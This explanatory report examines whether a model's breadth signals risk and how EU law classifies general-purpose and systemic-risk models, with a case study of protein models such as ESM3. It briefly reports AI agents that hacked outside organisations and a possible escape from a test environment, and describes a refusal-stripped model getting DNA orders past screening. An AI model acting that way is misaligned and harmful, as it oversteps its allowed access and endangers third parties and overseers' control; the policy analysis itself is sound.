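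A model can be dangerous without being broad, which is the usual objection to treating breadth as a sign of risk. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that specialised systems far smaller than a frontier model could serve as weapons if trained on carefully chosen data. Protein and genome models are the obvious candidates. If that is right, a biology model could fail every test of law and history and still need close attention. A low general score would then be good evidence of safety only for language models and others trained on similarly varied data.

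### Uses that nobody tested

A developer tests the version of a model that it plans to release, but later versions may be quite different. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5, a general model, that OpenAI trained further on data meant to help with beneficial research in the life sciences. OpenAI also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and gave access only to approved organisations.

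The new model scored 63.2% on a test of real laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on five of OpenAI's six tests for biological and chemical risk, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on making biological threats. The exception was virology troubleshooting, where GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses about ten times as much computing power per answer, did better than the specialist model.

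This case supports the premise, because ordinary fine-tuning for a good purpose made some of the original safety results out of date. It also complicates the objection about specialised models, because this specialised model got most of its ability from a general one. A regulator who looked only at specialised models would miss that source.

OpenAI could rerun the hazard tests because it made the new version itself, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who is fine-tuning it or for what. Removing a model's refusals can matter as much as adding knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes two versions of that model, one close to the released product and one without learned refusals. Both had the underlying ability to get DNA orders past safety screening, but on a task that involved doing so, the first refused outright and the second set a new record,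 although its method would be inconvenient in practice.

These examples don't show that danger increases with adaptability. GPT-5.5 became better at biology because OpenAI trained it on biology, not because it scores well on unfamiliar games, and people can misuse what a model already does well without adapting it. The premise is nearly true by definition, since an adaptable model can take on new tasks and some of those will be harmful. In practice, it means that the more adaptable a model is, the sooner its pre-release test results stop being a reliable guide.

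### One fault in many products

A model that many products share can do harm without being especially capable. Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the programs run on different models whose mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they all run on one model and wrongly reject the same people, that chance rises to one in ten, even though the total number of wrong rejections is the same.

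Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe the systemic risk from a single model that underlies hundreds of applications. If that model is biased, it could distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Using different models helps only if they fail differently, and models trained on similar data may well fail together. Hacker and colleagues also describe risks from combining a model with a large platform or with a public institution such as the police.

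*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes measuring wide use directly. It belongs to the same Joint Research Centre collection as the studies on generality and high-impact capabilities. The report defines a model's reach as the number of people who directly interact with it, whether through a chat window or through products that connect to the model over an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests). Providers above a reporting threshold would have to supply these figures, and high enough reach would trigger a closer look at whether the model poses systemic risk.

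Their report treats reach as a separate source of risk. Some risks, such as those from a model's biases, become systemic when enough people use the model, even if it is far less capable than frontier models. A cheap two-year-old model that powers thousands of customer service products could therefore pose more of this kind of risk than a much stronger model with few users. Hacker and colleagues make a related criticism of the EU AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. They see no clear reason why large-scale discrimination or false information should count as systemic only when it comes from these models.

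Counting direct users is practical, but it can miss the people most affected. In the hiring example, a few hundred recruiters might use the model to rank a million applicants who never interact with it. To capture this, a measure of reach would need to include the number of decisions a model influences, which providers may not know.

Breadth is only indirectly relevant to this premise. Companies can build more kinds of product on a broad model, so it is more likely to be widely used, and a fault in it is more likely to show up in unrelated parts of life. But the number of users also depends on price and distribution, so a transcription model that comes with every phone could reach an enormous number of people while doing only one task.

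### Laboratory images

The best-known test of whether images make a model more dangerous is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, an organisation that assesses AI models for biological risks. Its 322 original questions test practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses, especially how to troubleshoot failed experiments. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential but left out overtly hazardous material. Many questions include an image because the work requires recognising things by sight.

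Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker has to choose every correct one and no others. There are 15 possible answers with four statements and 1,023 with ten, so guessing rarely works. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult any source except language models and colleagues.

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT in April 2026, higher than any of the experts who took the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June. The highest published score is probably the 67.4% that xAI reports for Grok 4.6, though xAI ran the test itself, so small differences in method may account for part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* noted that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated but the VCT had not. Current VCT scores still leave some room for improvement.

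These totals don't show how much the images contribute. In the version SecureBio released in July 2026, 172 of the 279 questions need an image. On the 107 text-only questions, experts scored 21.1% and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in the Beam comparison, scored 56.4%. A text-only model can't process the images, but its user might be able to describe them, as in the products that pass a vision model's description to a language model. This would work less well for a novice, who may not know which details matter. Testing models on the image questions with the picture, with a novice's description, and with neither would show how much vision adds.

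### Novices in a real laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is also different from helping someone do it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based problems, with or without access to language models. Those with access were 4.16 times as accurate on average. On three of the four benchmarks with expert results, they beat the experts, who worked without language models. Language models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all they could from the models.

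*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result from a controlled trial in a real laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

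Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people in the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and the group got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

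Both studies used models from about the same time, so the difference in results probably comes from the type of task. A novice can copy a model's answer to a written question, but has to learn to handle cells without contaminating them. In the AI group, 60% of people uploaded pictures for the models to analyse, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing the work done was useful but that the models of 2025 weren't a good way to see it. The result may not hold for current models, which are much stronger and better at using video.

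### Voices, faces and other outputs

The evidence that a new modality creates a new hazard is much more straightforward for outputs. A text-only model can write the script for a fraudulent phone call, but imitating a relative's voice requires audio output. A model with video output can fake a colleague's face in a meeting, and one with image output can create sexual pictures of real people. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals already use AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, though there is little systematic data on how often this happens. Hacker and colleagues cite the case of Grok, which produced such images at scale on the social network X.

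In these cases the hazard comes from the modality, not breadth. A small program that only clones voices is enough for the phone call, and a general model can supply the script separately. A single model that holds a conversation in a cloned voice might make the fraud cheaper and more convincing, which would be a reason to worry about the combination. Gaps in safety training can add to the problem, because a model that has learned to refuse a request in text may not refuse it when it comes through an image or a recording.

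### Testing for the hazard itself

A regulator worried about biological weapons or cyberattacks could test for those capabilities and ignore breadth. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets out how to do this for biology. Each task should match one step on a path to harm, so that the results together indicate how far along the path a model could help someone get. Evaluators should give the models realistic tools and compare their performance with that of people whose skill level they have described precisely. Such a test would also catch a dangerous narrow model that a measure of breadth would miss.

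A direct test is better only if it measures the hazard. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict success in a laboratory, and that some tests with genetic sequences can be solved using simple features such as length. Tests with human participants avoid the first problem but are expensive and noisy. In a trial described in the Beam report, 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one participant accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but this is hard to establish because the trial had no group without AI.

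A stronger reply from defenders of breadth is that a hazard test covers only hazards that someone has thought of, and existing benchmarks miss some of those. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six popular benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in a benchmark tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs unreliably. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

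That finding arises partly because Prandi and colleagues used general benchmarks and left out specialised ones. Evaluators such as METR now test AI research directly. But the Code's list includes only what its authors thought of. A measure of breadth can indicate that a model is strong enough to have abilities nobody has looked for, but not what those abilities are or whether they are dangerous.

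### Which kinds of breadth carry the risk

For tasks, the evidence supports using general competence to decide which models to examine, since hazardous knowledge has grown with general competence from one generation of models to the next. The link is too weak to rank the leading models by danger, and it holds only for models with varied training data. A general test takes little effort compared with an eight-week trial, so a sensible regulator would use it first and run hazard tests on the models that score high enough.

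For modalities, the premise holds well for outputs such as voices and realistic images, and is plausible but unproven for laboratory photographs. A model's list of modalities is therefore useful for choosing which hazards to test. The number of modalities is much less useful, because a voice cloner with one dangerous output may need more attention than a model that accepts text, images, audio and video but produces only text.

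The claim about untested uses holds for adaptability. It is a reason to repeat hazard tests after fine-tuning and to be more cautious about releasing weights, since a release can't be undone. The correlations don't show whether a model that learns faster is also more dangerous, because Ren and colleagues compared what models already knew.

Wide use doesn't fit under any of the three. It depends on customers, and it can turn a recurring flaw in a mediocre model into a problem for a whole society, even if the model's capabilities don't change.

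## How EU law uses modalities, tasks and adaptability

Under the EU AI Act, a company that releases an AI model in the EU has to determine whether the model is general-purpose and, if so, whether it poses systemic risk. Modalities, tasks, adaptability and autonomy can all affect the answers, but none of them has a numerical threshold, whereas training compute has two.

A provider's duties depend on whether its model is general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name. According to the European Commission, providers of all general-purpose models must document them for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious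 incidents and protect the model against theft. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

### Whether a model is general-purpose

The Act's definition requires significant generality and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but gives developers no way to check for either. The Commission decided that it couldn't feasibly list all the capabilities and tasks that would qualify. Instead, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain an indicative test. The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if

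- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP, and
- it can generate language (as text or speech), or generate images or video from text.

Code counts as text. The compute figure is roughly what developers use to train a model with one billion weights on a large amount of data. The figure builds on a recital in which lawmakers wrote that models with at least a billion weights, trained on a large amount of data, should count as having significant generality.

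Compute reflects both the size of a model and the amount of data it processes. For language models, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens of training data

By this estimate, a model with one billion weights reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with ten billion weights after about 1.7 trillion. The test's main advantage is that a small company can do this calculation without running any benchmarks. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and says it may take benchmarks into account in future. The Joint Research Centre (2025) reports that its outside experts' work informed the guidelines, but the experts' ability scores and benchmark formula have no legal force.

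The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines set the compute threshold at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10²³ FLOP because universities and other non-commercial groups had trained the smaller models among its examples only for research.

Language has a special place in the test because the Commission thinks that models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. The evidence supports most of this, but it's unclear whether Wen's image-only models generate language in the Commission's sense, because they write words but output pictures.

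A model's inputs mostly don't affect whether it meets the test. Gemini 3 Pro accepts text, images, audio and video, but it would meet the test on its text output alone, just as a text-only model would. In a separate set of answers to common questions, the European Commission says that a model can achieve significant generality within one modality if that modality is flexible enough.

### Exceptions in both directions

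A model that passes the indicative test isn't general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Conversely, a model that fails the test is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has both properties. The Commission illustrates the first exception with several models trained for a single purpose. Each used 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold:

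| Model | What it produces | Indicative test | Commission's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber | Text | Pass | Not general-purpose |
| Image upscaler, which increases resolution | Images | Pass | Not general-purpose |
| Chess player | Moves | Fail | Not general-purpose |
| Music generator | Songs with lyrics | Pass | Not general-purpose |

The test alone would misclassify three of these four models. The music generator passes because singing lyrics counts as generating speech. The upscaler arguably shouldn't pass, since it makes images from other images rather than text, but the Commission treats it as passing and then excludes it for being narrow.

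So the exclusions depend on whether a model can perform only "a narrow set of tasks", and the Commission gives no way to measure that. Its examples are easy because each model does one job. If the transcriber could also translate speech, summarise meetings and answer questions about them, it would at some point become general-purpose, but the guidelines set no threshold for the number of tasks or the level of competence. The provider must judge for itself, and the Commission may later disagree.

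In the same set of answers, the Commission says that a model can still be general-purpose after a developer has fine-tuned it to be particularly good at a specific task. For example, a language model fine-tuned to draft contracts may still write poems and fix code.

It is also hard to see why a music generator is too narrow when image generators usually aren't. The Commission reasons that text-to-image and text-to-video models suit a wide range of distinct tasks because their outputs can vary so much. An image generator can make a poster, an anatomical drawing and a product photograph, but a music generator can also write an advertising jingle, a film score and a lullaby. Either list could count as three tasks or one, depending on how finely tasks are divided. The recital on large generative models doesn't explain the difference, because it mentions audio alongside images and video.

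The Commission gives no example of the opposite exception, where a model fails the indicative test but is still general-purpose. This exception matters most for models with unusual outputs, and the dispute over the protein model ESM3 depends on it.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them risks an investigation even if a court might eventually agree with the provider.

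### Models that change

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pre-training run as part of the same model's life. On this reading, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further on biology, is legally the same model as GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 poses systemic risk, OpenAI's duty to keep assessing that risk also covers GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

By contrast, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

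This spares thousands of small companies from having to document someone else's model, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its learned refusals, or train it on virology, with far less than a third of the original compute. The modified model would be more dangerous, but the person who modified it would not become its provider.

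### The presumption of systemic risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold in the first test. Under the Act's *Recital 111*, this total includes pre-training, generating artificial training data and fine-tuning.

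High compute doesn't guarantee high capability. By the estimate above, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B reaches the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after about 4 trillion training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion, which put it well over the threshold, but it scored only 0.52 on the benchmark formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for high-impact capabilities, below the borderline of 0.99.

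A compute threshold can also miss a model with high-impact capabilities, and this error is harder to correct than including a model that lacks them. Under the Act, a model that matches the best models has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But the Commission hasn't adopted any test for such capabilities other than compute, and it says that, for now, only compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify it. If a developer matched the leading models with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, its model would probably escape the extra duties until the Commission designated it.

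Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists and can be tested.

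### How a provider can contest it

With its notification, a provider can argue that its model, as an exception, doesn't pose systemic risk despite being over the threshold. The most direct argument is that the model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones. The provider should support this with benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, with forecasts, such as extrapolations from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, including the model's size, training data, input and output modalities, expected use of tools, and the amount of material it can process at once.

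Modalities could matter a lot in deciding whether a model has high-impact capabilities. Suppose a company trains a video generator with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company could show that the model takes in text, produces only video, uses no tools and can't answer science questions. The model is clearly less capable overall than GPT-6 Astra, but it may be the best video generator in the world. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't specify whether to compare it with all general-purpose models or only with other video generators. Annex XIII, the list of criteria for designation, mentions thresholds "for each modality", which suggests comparing it only with other video generators.

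The provider has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards are not grounds for exemption. A model that could help someone make a weapon still poses systemic risk in the legal sense even if a filter blocks such requests, although the filter can help the provider meet its duty to reduce the risk.

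The provider's extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, which could happen if later training greatly improved the model.

These disputes may become more common because the standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the best models, while the compute threshold has stayed the same. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. Many of them won't be among the most advanced, so providers could routinely make an argument that lawmakers meant for exceptional cases.

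### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

Annex XIII, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has seven criteria, labelled (a) to (g). The first three are the number of weights, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of training compute. Points (d) and (e) cover modalities and capabilities, and the last two cover business users and registered end-users. Only the business-user criterion includes a number. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. The Commission must still weigh this against the other criteria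 before it designates the model.

Points (d) and (e) contain most of the notions of breadth. The Commission hasn't adopted a measure for any of them, though some are much easier to establish than others.

Point (d) begins with "the input and output modalities of the model" and gives text to text, text to image and "multi-modality" as examples. The Commission can usually find a model's modalities on its model card, but it has no agreed way to decide how well a model must use a modality for that modality to count. This matters for models like GPT-5, which could read chessboards much better than sheet music.

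The next phrase refers to "state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality", but the Commission hasn't set any. The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP applies equally to text models and video generators. To set a threshold for images, the Commission would first need a test that still separates the leading models, which MMMU-Pro no longer does. It would then have to decide whether reaching the threshold in one modality is enough for a model to count as having high-impact capabilities.

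The last phrase is "the specific type of inputs and outputs (e.g. biological sequences)". You can easily check whether a model reads or writes DNA or protein sequences, but there is no agreed measure of how much that should count towards designation. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and the indicative test in its guidelines doesn't mention biological sequences. A model that outputs only such sequences would therefore have to qualify as general-purpose through the exception before the Commission could designate it.

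Point (e), on capabilities, begins with "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities". There are hundreds of these, but no official selection. The closest thing to one is the set of four benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues combined, but only as a demonstration.

The Commission must consider "the number of tasks without additional training". No agreed count exists, because the total depends on who wrote the list of tasks. The wording also leaves open what counts as training. In-context learning does not change the model's weights, so tasks learned that way should probably count, but a stricter reader could include only tasks the model can do without examples.

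"Adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks" has no agreed measure either. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to one for learning by trial and error, but a regulator that adopted it would have to specify the scaffold, because the scaffold greatly affected GPT-6 Astra's score. A test that allowed fine-tuning would measure something different, because the result would depend heavily on the training data the tester supplied.

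The Commission could use METR's time horizon to measure the "level of autonomy", but it would have to choose a cut-off in hours and decide how to treat work other than software. The annex pairs autonomy with "scalability", which it doesn't define. Scalability could mean how much a model improves with more computing power or how many copies can run at once, and these would need quite different tests.

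The final phrase is "the tools it has access to". An evaluator can list a model's tools, but the company that builds a product on the model often chooses them, so the same model may have very different tools in different products. There is no agreed way to compare, say, a model that can use a web browser with one that can run laboratory equipment.

The Commission can still designate a model when there are no agreed measures, because the law requires an overall assessment. That would work for a model that nearly matched the leading models on everything. If the model were borderline, the provider would find it much harder to predict the decision or to show that it was wrong.

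A provider can ask for a reassessment from six months after designation, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. One plausible reason is that newer models have overtaken the designated one. Article 52 allows the Commission to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII through a delegated act, a rule it can adopt without passing a new law. Doing so could make both designation and reassessment more predictable.

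### Capabilities in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses many of the same concepts after a model has been classified. The Code is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

An appendix to that chapter lists sources of systemic risk in three groups: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the conditions in which people use it. The capabilities include obviously dangerous ones, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make weapons. They also include capabilities that are not harmful in themselves, such as operating autonomously, learning new tasks, planning over long periods, processing several modalities and using tools.

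The conditions of use include access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. The European Commission cites these provisions, and those on autonomy and long-term planning, as part of how the Code deals with AI agents. Autonomy depends partly on the scaffold, so it helps that a provider has to consider the likely conditions of use as well as the model's weights.

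Annex XIII and the Code thus use breadth for different purposes. Under Annex XIII, a model's modalities can help decide whether its provider has extra duties. Under the Code, a provider that already has those duties uses the list to work out how harm might occur, which requires no threshold. For example, if its model produces realistic speech, the provider should consider whether criminals could use it to impersonate people.

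The Code is weak on testing because it doesn't set a standard benchmark or a minimum level for each capability. Providers therefore have to choose their own evaluations, and the popular general benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined would leave gaps.

### Enforcement so far

Providers' obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission relied on informal cooperation for the first year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models, could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

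The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and order a provider to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission also adopted detailed rules for its investigations in July 2026, which Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) says include access to models through APIs. The AI Office therefore has the power to run its own tests of breadth rather than rely on a provider's scores.

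The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk.

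A week later the Commission designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms and search engines. It designated Reddit and Roblox on the same day (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The decision concerns ChatGPT as an online service and doesn't classify any of OpenAI's models as posing systemic risk under the AI Act.

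Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market, so an unreleased model could fall outside the rules however broad its abilities.

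There are two arguments against that reading. The Commission's guidelines treat pre-training as the start of a model's life and apply the duty to manage systemic risk throughout it. The Commission also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as use that is essential to a service the company sells. Neither argument clearly covers a model that a company only tests and never releases.

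The compute threshold has been in dispute for longer. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed its priorities for the year, according to a press report summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The rules for investigations, which the Commission adopted in July, came first. A review of the compute threshold was also a priority. The criteria for systemic risk were among the items set aside, though it was unclear whether that meant a delay beyond 2026.

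By April, the Commission still hadn't committed to a new threshold, and Article 51 still sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP after the July 2026 amendments. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold or on Annex XIII, revised its 2025 guidelines, or designated any model under Annex XIII. It also doesn't appear to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires, so outsiders can't easily check which models it puts in that class.

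The European Commission has said that it could change the compute threshold, add further thresholds, or both. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would spare many providers from notifying the Commission about models that are no longer near the frontier. But more of the efficient, highly capable models would then fall below it, and the Commission would have to use criteria it hasn't yet made measurable to decide whether to designate them.

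## Protein and genome models as a hard case

The European Commission's indicative test treats language as the main sign that a model is general-purpose. The protein model ESM3 is a good check on that idea because it handles several kinds of data and performs several tasks without retraining, but all the data and tasks concern proteins. Whether such models count as general-purpose matters because the Commission can't designate even a dangerous protein model as posing systemic risk unless it does.

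### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, trained one network on protein sequence, structure and function. For each position in the chain, the model can receive a token for the amino acid, a token for the local shape and several tokens for the protein's function.

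ESM3 learned to predict randomly hidden tokens in data from 2.78 billion natural proteins. Its training loss is the average of −ln p over the hidden tokens, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. Because any part of a protein's data can be hidden in training, a user can supply any part and ask for the rest. ESM3 can predict a structure from a sequence, propose a sequence that should fold into a given structure, or design a new protein from a few fixed atoms and some keywords.

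In the best-known demonstration, the researchers specified a few amino acid positions that make certain jellyfish and coral proteins glow, and ESM3 designed the rest. They chose 88 of the tens of thousands of candidates to make in the laboratory. One that glowed was unlike any known fluorescent protein, but about 50 times dimmer than natural ones. Starting from that design, ESM3 produced another that is about as bright as natural ones, although it differs from its closest known relative at 96 of 229 positions.

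### Broad within one field

ESM3 is multimodal if sequences, structures and descriptions of function count as different kinds of data. The model gains from combining them, although they could be seen as three descriptions of the same object. Hayes (2025) reports, in the supplement to the paper's journal version, that the largest model's loss on amino acids falls from 1.84 to 1.21 when it is also given the structure. That is like narrowing the choice from about six equally likely amino acids to about three.

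Adding modalities does not improve a model in every respect. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* tested the expectation that multimodal protein models would agree better with models of evolution. ESM2, an older, sequence-only model, agreed with the models of evolution more than the multimodal ESM3 did.

ESM3 also adapts well within its field. Fine-tuning raised the largest version's success rate on a set of hard design problems from 26.8% to 65.5%. *ESM3*, the announcement from its developer EvolutionaryScale, lists uses that other researchers found for earlier models in the family, such as improving antibodies and predicting the clinical effects of mutations. Two companies fine-tuned one of these earlier models to detect dangerous COVID variants, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them.

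These tasks are distinct because each has its own test of success. A predicted structure has to match the measured one, and a fluorescent protein has to glow. But ESM3 can't summarise a paper, translate a letter or explain one of its own designs in a sentence. Evaluators couldn't give it ADeLe's questions, because they are all text.

The language test is therefore a sensible measure of breadth across fields, because a model that can't use language can't do most of the tasks people give general-purpose models. But the test also determines whether the law can treat a model as a systemic risk, and a model can be dangerous in one field without being capable in many.

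Genome models raise the same problem with a different mix of modalities. Evo, a model with 7 billion weights, was trained on 2.7 million genomes of microbes and the viruses that infect them. It reads only DNA, but Nguyen (2024) calls it "naturally multimodal" because it can design DNA, RNA and proteins together. DNA contains the instructions for the other two, so Evo covers all three kinds of molecule with one format, unlike ESM3, which uses three formats for proteins alone. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, adds plants and animals to the training data. None of these models writes sentences, so the language test excludes them all.

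### The argument that EU law has a blind spot

Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that EU law should require providers of biological models to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, for example by restricting access. They think lawmakers had biological risks in mind, because Annex XIII of the AI Act mentions biological sequences and a recital on systemic risk mentions lower barriers to developing weapons. But these provisions are relevant only if a model is general-purpose, and the Act doesn't settle whether a model that is general within one field qualifies. The Commission's guidelines resolve this doubt against biological models, because they look for an ability to generate language.

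ESM3 could still qualify under the guidelines, because the Commission allows exceptions to its test. One argument for an exception is that even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters, more than the one billion that a recital links to significant generality.

The main argument against counting ESM3 as general-purpose is that the Commission gives models trained specifically for weather or physical systems as examples that don't qualify. A weather model can also perform several distinct tasks, such as forecasting rain, wind and storms. If the Commission accepted ESM3 because of its range within biology, it would have to explain why range within meteorology doesn't count.

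### ESM3's compute and its keywords

Two factual claims in this argument are wrong. Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the open version of ESM3, which anyone can download, and give its training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold in the guidelines. That figure belongs to the largest version, as the Hayes supplement shows:

| Version | Weights | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ FLOP |
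|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (open) | 1.4 billion | about 320 billion | about 2.7 × 10²¹ | 37 times lower |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.47 × 10²² | 4 times lower |
| Large | 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 11 times higher |

The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token confirms this, giving about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations for the small version (6 × 1.4 billion weights × 320 billion tokens). The often-quoted 771 billion tokens is the number of unique tokens in the full dataset, not the number the small version processed.

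The error matters because it means the open version fails both halves of the Commission's test. The largest version is the only one that fails on language alone, and users can access it only through a hosted service, which Qureshi and colleagues note includes safety filters.

They also write that ESM3 receives no human-language input "at any stage", although they describe users prompting it with keywords about a protein's function. Hayes and colleagues took the vocabulary of 68,103 keywords, each one or two words long, from written descriptions of proteins. ESM3 can predict these keywords as well as accept them, so it both takes in and produces some human language.

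This probably doesn't change the legal result. ESM3 treats keywords as an unordered set, so it can't distinguish "A blocks B" from "B blocks A" or produce a sentence. A list of labels hardly allows the communication and reasoning that led the Commission to choose language. But the keywords do show that "generates language" is less clear-cut than it looks. A developer could attach a small language model to ESM3 that turns requests into prompts and results into paragraphs. The combined product would generate text, but its protein capabilities would be unchanged.

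### How much such models add to biological risk

Whether the gap in the law matters depends on how dangerous these models are, which researchers disagree about. Qureshi and colleagues divide the path to a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They call these judgments subjective and haven't tested them.

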